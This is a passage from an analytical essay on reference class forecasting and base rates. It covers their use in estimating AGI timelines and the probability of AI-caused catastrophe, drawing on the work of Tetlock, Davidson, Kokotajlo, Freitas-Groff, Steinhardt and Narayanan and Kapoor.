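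Over the four years, Chang and colleagues found that an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11%. But in the first year they also tested scenario training, which left out comparison classes and taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst cases. It resembled an inside view, and it worked just as well. The 119 people with probability training did 10% better than the 152 controls, and the 113 with scenario training did 11% better. From the second year on, the researchers merged the two modules, so the later results don't show the effect of base rates alone either.

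The evidence about comparison classes in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together across 6,714 explanations, and only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better scores. Kokotajlo wondered whether questions that have a good reference class are easier. Chang and colleagues had scored each forecast against the average for the same question, which removes most of that effect. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and those who ticked the comparison-class box may have been better forecasters anyway. Chang and colleagues also warned against concluding that the other principles did nothing.

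All this evidence covers a narrow range of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year ahead, whereas people who forecast AGI were usually looking decades ahead. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers tried to pick questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. In his earlier study of political experts, however, accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

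Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good, adopted the work enthusiastically. The foundation Open Philanthropy called the training experiment "especially compelling" in its post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours described Tetlock's work as "so core to living well" when it introduced his second interview, *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Kokotajlo was more careful, noting in 2019 that the research did not directly show that reference classes would help with advanced AI. He still recommended using the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined", because the tournament's best practices seemed to him to be general skills.

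### Sixty-four failures

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that some events have no reference class, so people can only state a degree of belief based on whatever evidence they have. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried to do somewhat better for AGI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

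He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every value of that chance was equally likely. After n failures, the probability of success in the next trial is then 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

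Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. He replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" of 1/N, which expresses how hard the problem looked at the outset. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

1/(N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

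k/(N + n + k − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule and the 20% above (16/81), while setting it to 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Failures lower the estimate less when N is larger, so a starting estimate of 1/1000 falls only to 1/1064 after 64 years of failure. Davidson argued that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon, and that a very low forecast has to come from a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

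The reference classes are there to supply N. Davidson used four, and applying his formula to each shows how much depends on the choice:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 9%, or below 4% |
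| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson had the best data for the conjectures, which he thought were the least relevant class. For the class he considered most relevant, he had a list of 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and he had to use his judgment to correct for the failures it left out. By contrast, in John Venn's example of choosing between Englishmen and consumptives, there were good records for both classes. Davidson called all four arguments weak and said that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He also admitted that he sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting forecast seemed unreasonable.

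The start date matters most when N is small. At 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, 8.9% if it starts in 1956, and 3.3% if it starts in 1650. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%, or about 5% if each ancient year counts only in proportion to its technological progress. At 1/1000, starting in 1956 rather than 2000 makes no visible difference.

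Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so more trials would occur before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% with the research definition and to 15% with the computing one. The computing definition gave 28% when he also assumed a high first-trial probability and a start in 2000. He averaged over the versions, with a tenth of the initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

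In a LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic thought it made no sense to talk of a "first trial" at AGI, and called the idea "useless". A defender answered that the model depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it, and not much on its picture of repeated trials. The table shows that the defender is right, but this means the forecast depends mostly on the part that Davidson himself called weak.

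The forecast deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI was to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By December 2026 the same omission made them look too low. AI systems were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the historical rate at which people settled conjectures no longer applied even to that reference class. Davidson's rule cannot take account of this progress. Counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures lowers the central calendar-year estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. His 8% was a reasonable starting point for someone who knew only what his imagined recluse knew, but by late 2026 everyone following the field knew more than that.

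### Kokotajlo's two lists

Davidson had a named set of classes, a formula and a list of weaknesses. Three months later Kokotajlo argued that most people who spoke of an outside view had nothing of the kind. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, asked effective altruists and LessWrong's members to stop using the term. "Tabooing" a word is a LessWrong exercise in which people do without it and say what they mean instead. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the things that people had called outside and inside views:

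| "Outside view" | "Inside view" |
|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for why it is the right one |
| Deferring to many people, as in a survey of experts | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive | The same model |
| Reference classes; averaging several methods; correcting for a bias; distrust of claims that sound weird; priors, including intuitive ones | A causal model, or any model at all; imagining the case in detail; expertise in the subject |

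He felt that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class, but he had not counted them. The lists are better evidence, since anyone who took part in these discussions could check them against their own experience. One person who did so replied that the people he talked to usually made clear whether they meant a trend, a survey or something else.

Kokotajlo's main objection was that people were extending the good reputation of reference class forecasting to practices that nobody had tested in the same way. His example was people who say that their community is biased towards expecting AGI soon and therefore, "in accordance with the outside view", move their forecast later. Kahneman and Tversky had corrected biases with data from past cases, whereas these people chose the size of the correction by intuition and ignored any biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo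 included himself in the criticism. His 2019 review had treated the success of simple trend extrapolations against Tetlock's experts as strong evidence for the outside view.

He liked most of the practices and wanted people to name the one they were using: reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference, intuition or a wild guess. He suggested "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or loose similarities, and "independent impression" for what someone thinks before deferring to others. He considered restoring the strict meaning of "outside view" but decided to drop the term.

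Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He predicted that people would choose whichever cases gave the answer they wanted and call that "reference class forecasting" instead. He proposed treating an argument as an analogy if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than they differ from one another. By this test, comparing AGI with five similar inventions would be an analogy, but a very mixed class passes easily. Hanson's growth modes, for example, differ so much from one another that AI might well fit among them. Yudkowsky's 2005 requirement that a single process lie behind every case is stricter.

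### Patterns and mechanisms

Several people who accepted much of this criticism still wanted to keep the terms. A reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* on LessWrong had welcomed it at first, because calling Hanson's argument from growth modes an "outside view" seemed to overstate its strength. But the reviewer kept using both terms, having found a real difference between the two lists. People use the methods on the first list to look for patterns and ask what usually happens, and those on the second to look for mechanisms and make specific claims about how something works. Knowing which kind of argument is being made helps in judging it, but the reviewer did not think that either kind was better in general or that "outside" meant scientifically proven.

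Another reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but that nobody proposes giving up those concepts. The reviewer also reported that the slogan "taboo outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that others had found the slogan useful and that a poll would be the way to settle the matter.

One of the first commenters made a stronger case that Tetlock's results have some bearing on the wider family of methods. He argued that forecasters in the tournament also had many reference classes to choose from for each question, and this did not ruin their forecasts. He added that people who reason about complicated events from their own causal models often do badly, so a crude pattern may work better. His example from AI was the argument that AI reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so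 human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had already described machines from decades earlier as roughly insect-level, which suggested to the commenter that people form this impression too easily. Another participant thought that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and the commenter agreed that a careful comparison of machines with insects would make the old cases less relevant.

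The example shows that a pattern can be useful without a frequency. Three or four cases were enough to justify asking for better evidence, though not to put a probability on the claim. The defenders are right that patterns differ from mechanisms, but their replies don't answer Kokotajlo's objection, because the tournament tested only one kind of argument from patterns and the term "outside view" covers other kinds as well.

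"Outside view" has acquired still other meanings. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Inside vs. outside view*, gives the strict definition and two other contrasts. One is between a view that someone reached alone and a view that takes other people's disagreement into account. The other is between seeing a problem in the first person and in the third, as when a patient explains their behaviour by their reasons and a doctor explains it by brain chemistry.

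### "Base rates" and "on priors"

People began to use "base rate" more loosely at about the same time, though the evidence for this is thinner. In October 2015, in the Econlib post that quoted the Renzetti example, Caplan wrote that most people would forecast better if they "relied on base rates alone". He meant long-run trends, which he trusted over the latest news, and the record of disaster predictions. "When anyone forecasts any specific major disaster, I scoff", he wrote, arguing that almost all such predictions fail. He had won public bets on elections with this approach, but he gave no count of disaster predictions. Within a few paragraphs, the post thus used "base rate" for both the measured 62% in the Renzetti example and an unmeasured "almost all".

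"Prior" already covered hunches, so its meaning had less room to widen, but a listener can mistake a hunch for a statistic. Kokotajlo's 2021 list included people who said that an event was unlikely "on priors" when their prior came from raw intuition. He first suggested the phrase as a replacement for "outside view", then added a friend's warning that it has similar problems, and advised speakers to say whether their prior comes from intuition, a reference class or a model.

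Nobody appears to have counted how often people use either phrase loosely, so we don't know whether the habit has grown since. The argument about it has continued. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (January 2026) and *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* (June 2026) still linked to *Taboo "Outside View"*.

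## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over base rates for AI catastrophe

In 2023 "P(doom)", an old rationalist in-joke, became a standard question for AI researchers. The term means a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, gives answers from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 95% or more for Yudkowsky. Human extinction has never happened, and people disagree about what follows from that, so a base rate does not easily narrow the range.

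### Starting from zero

Some sceptics argue that any estimate of the danger from AI should start at zero, because Tetlock advised forecasters to start from the base rate and the base rate of human extinction is zero.

Zero is correct as a frequency, but it can't serve as a starting probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so a forecaster who starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Cosmos Institute also rejects Andreessen's 0%, arguing that nobody can rule out an event that has never happened and whose conditions nobody has tested.

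A run of non-events does justify a low probability, and Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted for AI timelines, is one way to calculate it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) went through a timeline of historic inventions and selected those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His results imply that he counted 81. None of them killed everyone, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/83 chance of doing so, or 1.2%. He instead used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours probabilities close to 0 or 1 over those in the middle. This is equivalent to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record, and gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

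The 81 is a count of stories that one person found plausible, and he also tried counting in other ways:

| What counts as a trial | Trials, none fatal | Estimate for the next one | Chance per trial that would make this record a 1-in-100 fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct kind of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Past inventions likely to have seemed threatening, judging by the share of today's that do | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

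By the standard in the last column, nine harmless kinds of invention can't rule out even a one-in-three chance that the tenth is fatal.

Freitas-Groff also lists a yearly rate, calculated from the lifetime of *Homo sapiens*. It is 2.5 in a million, or about 0.01% over fifty years. For nearly all of that time, though, nobody had a technology that could kill everyone. He thought his figures based on inventions were too high, partly because they don't account for humanity's long survival.

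Humanity's record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have recorded a past human extinction. Anyone looking back will find an unbroken record of survival, whether their ancestors were safe or just lucky. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by counting events that leave witnesses, such as smaller catastrophes and the extinction of other species.

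### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the base rate of smaller catastrophes. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year, all of them epidemics, wars or famines.

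He put the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or 5% over the next 25 years. This figure comes from a curve based on his data, in which frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity, so an event ten times as deadly should be a tenth as common. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a working draft of the post, he listed 17 events since 230 BC. Only two killed at least 10% of humanity: the Plague of Justinian (about 15%) and the Black Death (about 27%). Both came before 1500. Two events in 2,250 years is about 0.09% a year, less than half his figure. But the recorded rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which he attributed to better records, so the list probably leaves out some early disasters.

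Steinhardt then added another 10% for AI over the same 25 years, twice the base rate he started from. No technology had caused a catastrophe on this scale, and he agreed that this should lower the estimate. He raised it because AI shares features with things that had caused one. It can copy itself and adapt, as a germ does, and AI systems might coordinate as groups of people do in war. He used history to identify these features, but his argument was about mechanisms, and the 10% was his personal expectation.

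### From asteroids to mammoths

Freitas-Groff collected many more classes and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. These are his fifty-year figures:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly arrived, more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
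| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The high end comes from humans' effect on megafauna, the very large animals. After humans arrived, 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) died out. The low end comes from asteroids, exploding stars and other threats whose frequency scientists can estimate. The 58.5% for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall. A recall is much less severe than extinction, and he gave that class little weight.

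Further choices within each class change the estimate, even when the fossil evidence is the same. About half of all megafauna species disappeared after humans arrived, so if the class contains only humans, the estimate is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so the estimate for a great ape picked at random is 6.25%. For one of the 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. He also had to compress thousands of years of hunting into fifty years of AI, using assumptions from Cotra's model about how much computation AI would perform.

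The result even depends on the method of averaging. The arithmetic mean of his classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03% because very small values pull it down sharply. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 0.1%. He reported an overall range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Freitas-Groff knew that critics would call this reference class tennis. He answered that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of results helps to show which estimates are reasonable. The exercise also shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction above 50%, for example, has to rely on the megafauna. This is a good defence of the exercise, because two people who disagree can see what to argue about, even if they still can't settle who is right. The ends of his range differ by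 a factor of about 1,700, and he concluded that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large".

He was most surprised by how much higher the numbers were for AI taking control of resources that people would otherwise have, with averages of 16% to 26%. Humans, governments and corporations have all acquired large shares of the world's resources without wiping out everyone else. But AI's share of resources doesn't measure the probability of disaster, since AI could run a quarter of the economy on its owners' instructions.

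### The Persuasion Tournament

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock among the organisers, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months estimating threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds, and the organisers paid those who succeeded in persuading others. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

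The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. One later recalled that they disagreed mainly about whether AI would transform the world this century, which comes before any question about extinction. A follow-up study traced many of the disputes to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

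If the superforecasters had started from base rates, their written explanations should show which ones. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters mostly speculated instead of using quantitative models, especially when estimating the chance of a bad outcome once powerful AI exists. The speculation included that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, killing everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. On this account, the 0.38% is a judgement by people known for using base rates, and it should not be quoted as a base rate.

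### A matter of degree

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not make policy from such probabilities. They wrote that extinction from AI has no reference class, but called this "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has one correct class. For a coin toss, past tosses are an excellent guide. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. Tetlock suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could belong with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor considered AI extinction much harder still, arguing that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents don't help in judging whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

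Freitas-Groff's work gives a rough idea of how large this difference of degree is. Changing the reference class changes the insurer's estimate by a fifth, but it changes Freitas-Groff's by a factor of more than a thousand. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the numbers, though they go too far in saying that the comparisons are uninformative. The megafauna died out at much higher rates in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside them. That gives some reason to worry more about a sudden arrival of superhuman AI than a gradual one, even if nobody can turn it into a percentage.

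Scientists can put a percentage on the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though no asteroid has wiped out humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to large ones, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Freitas-Groff tried something similar for AI, fitting curves to the number of deaths in a database of AI accidents and extending them to eight billion deaths, but none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

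Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a forecaster's track record can't make up for the missing reference class. They considered two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overestimates rare events. Her forecasts differ from the truth on only one question in a hundred, and even there the effect on her score is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that the first forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, or about a hundred million for a better logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

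These numbers are so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions are much larger than the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that noise cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. But nobody can collect a thousand questions about human extinction, and someone who judges the risk of bank failures well may still be wrong about AI. Their conclusion holds because there is no suitable reference class, and the arithmetic of scoring adds little support.

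They listed several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the kind of person who joins the AI safety community, and deliberately left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They defended the omission by saying that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their estimates. This argument puts the burden of proof on one side, as the argumentative use of a base rate does, but it is openly based on a claim about legitimate government and not on a statistic.

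A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about an event without a reference class. When a US official called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, implying a threshold of about 0.015%.

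### Numbers without a class

Forecasters who defended giving probabilities of human extinction from AI agreed that it has no clear reference class, but thought the probabilities useful anyway. People interpret words such as "unlikely" or "negligible" very differently. With numbers, two people can see how far apart they are, and how much each would change their mind if a particular thing happened.

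Stating beliefs as numbers can reveal that they conflict. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These answers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. She probably wouldn't have noticed the conflict if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried". This check needs no reference class, but it doesn't show which of the three numbers she should change.

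The defenders also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% probability of an invasion before 2023. By 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, it had reached 70%, while some commentators were still predicting that Russia would not invade. This is evidence that a crowd can follow a developing crisis. But forecasters had many past invasions to compare this one with, and the question had an answer within weeks.

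The Cosmos Institute essay argues that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30% to be wrong, since both survival and extinction are compatible with it. The same is true of any single 30% forecast, including one about rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of them, and people can check whether it rains on about 30% of those days. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a given kind of training makes models deceptive. Those tests can count against a high or low P(doom) if the person who gave it has said in advance which results would change it. Most people who give a number don't do this, so the criticism is fair for the usual practice, though not for every possible use of a probability.

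### Base rates in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some people were arguing that AI had made ordinary base rates obsolete. *You are moving out of your reference class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, was about personal ambition, not catastrophe. It argued to researchers and entrepreneurs that the usual failure rates came from people who had worked without AI, and were becoming as outdated as travel times from the age of horses. It also argued that people should attempt more, because the best outcome for a project had improved enormously while the worst was still total failure.

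This is Yudkowsky's old argument that a trend is a poor guide once its cause has changed. It justifies distrusting the old failure rate, but not adopting any particular new one. A young mathematician replied that AI sped up his own work by 1.25 times at best, and asked whether anyone had achieved the fivefold gain he thought the post suggested. He was asking for a new reference class of people who already worked with AI. Such a class can exist, unlike one for extinction, but the tools were improving so fast that figures from 2025 would soon have been out of date as well.

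The LessWrong post *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* (June 2026) argued that P(doom) is vague, encourages fatalism and leads people to count the same evidence twice when they adjust towards one another's estimates. In the discussion, the host of a debate show about AI risk defended asking guests for the number, saying that more than a third of them did not accept that the probability lay between 10% and 90%. Some of them got stuck on basic questions about what such a probability means, and others gave a figure such as 0.1%. He also found that guests' views on policy often followed from whether their number fell within the range he thought sensible. By his account, the question yields about one bit of information, far less than a figure such as 15% appears to contain.

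The post also treated the outside view as mainly an average of other people's opinions. A participant in the Persuasion Tournament objected that he formed his by choosing reference classes and weighting them. He mentioned modern humans meeting Neanderthals, and the first governments that tried to train a standing army not to stage a coup. The post's author admitted to being a bit sloppy. Another commenter asked what base rate there could be for an unprecedented and poorly understood technology causing doom. The Neanderthal example is a single case, and nobody in the discussion said how many such armies there were.
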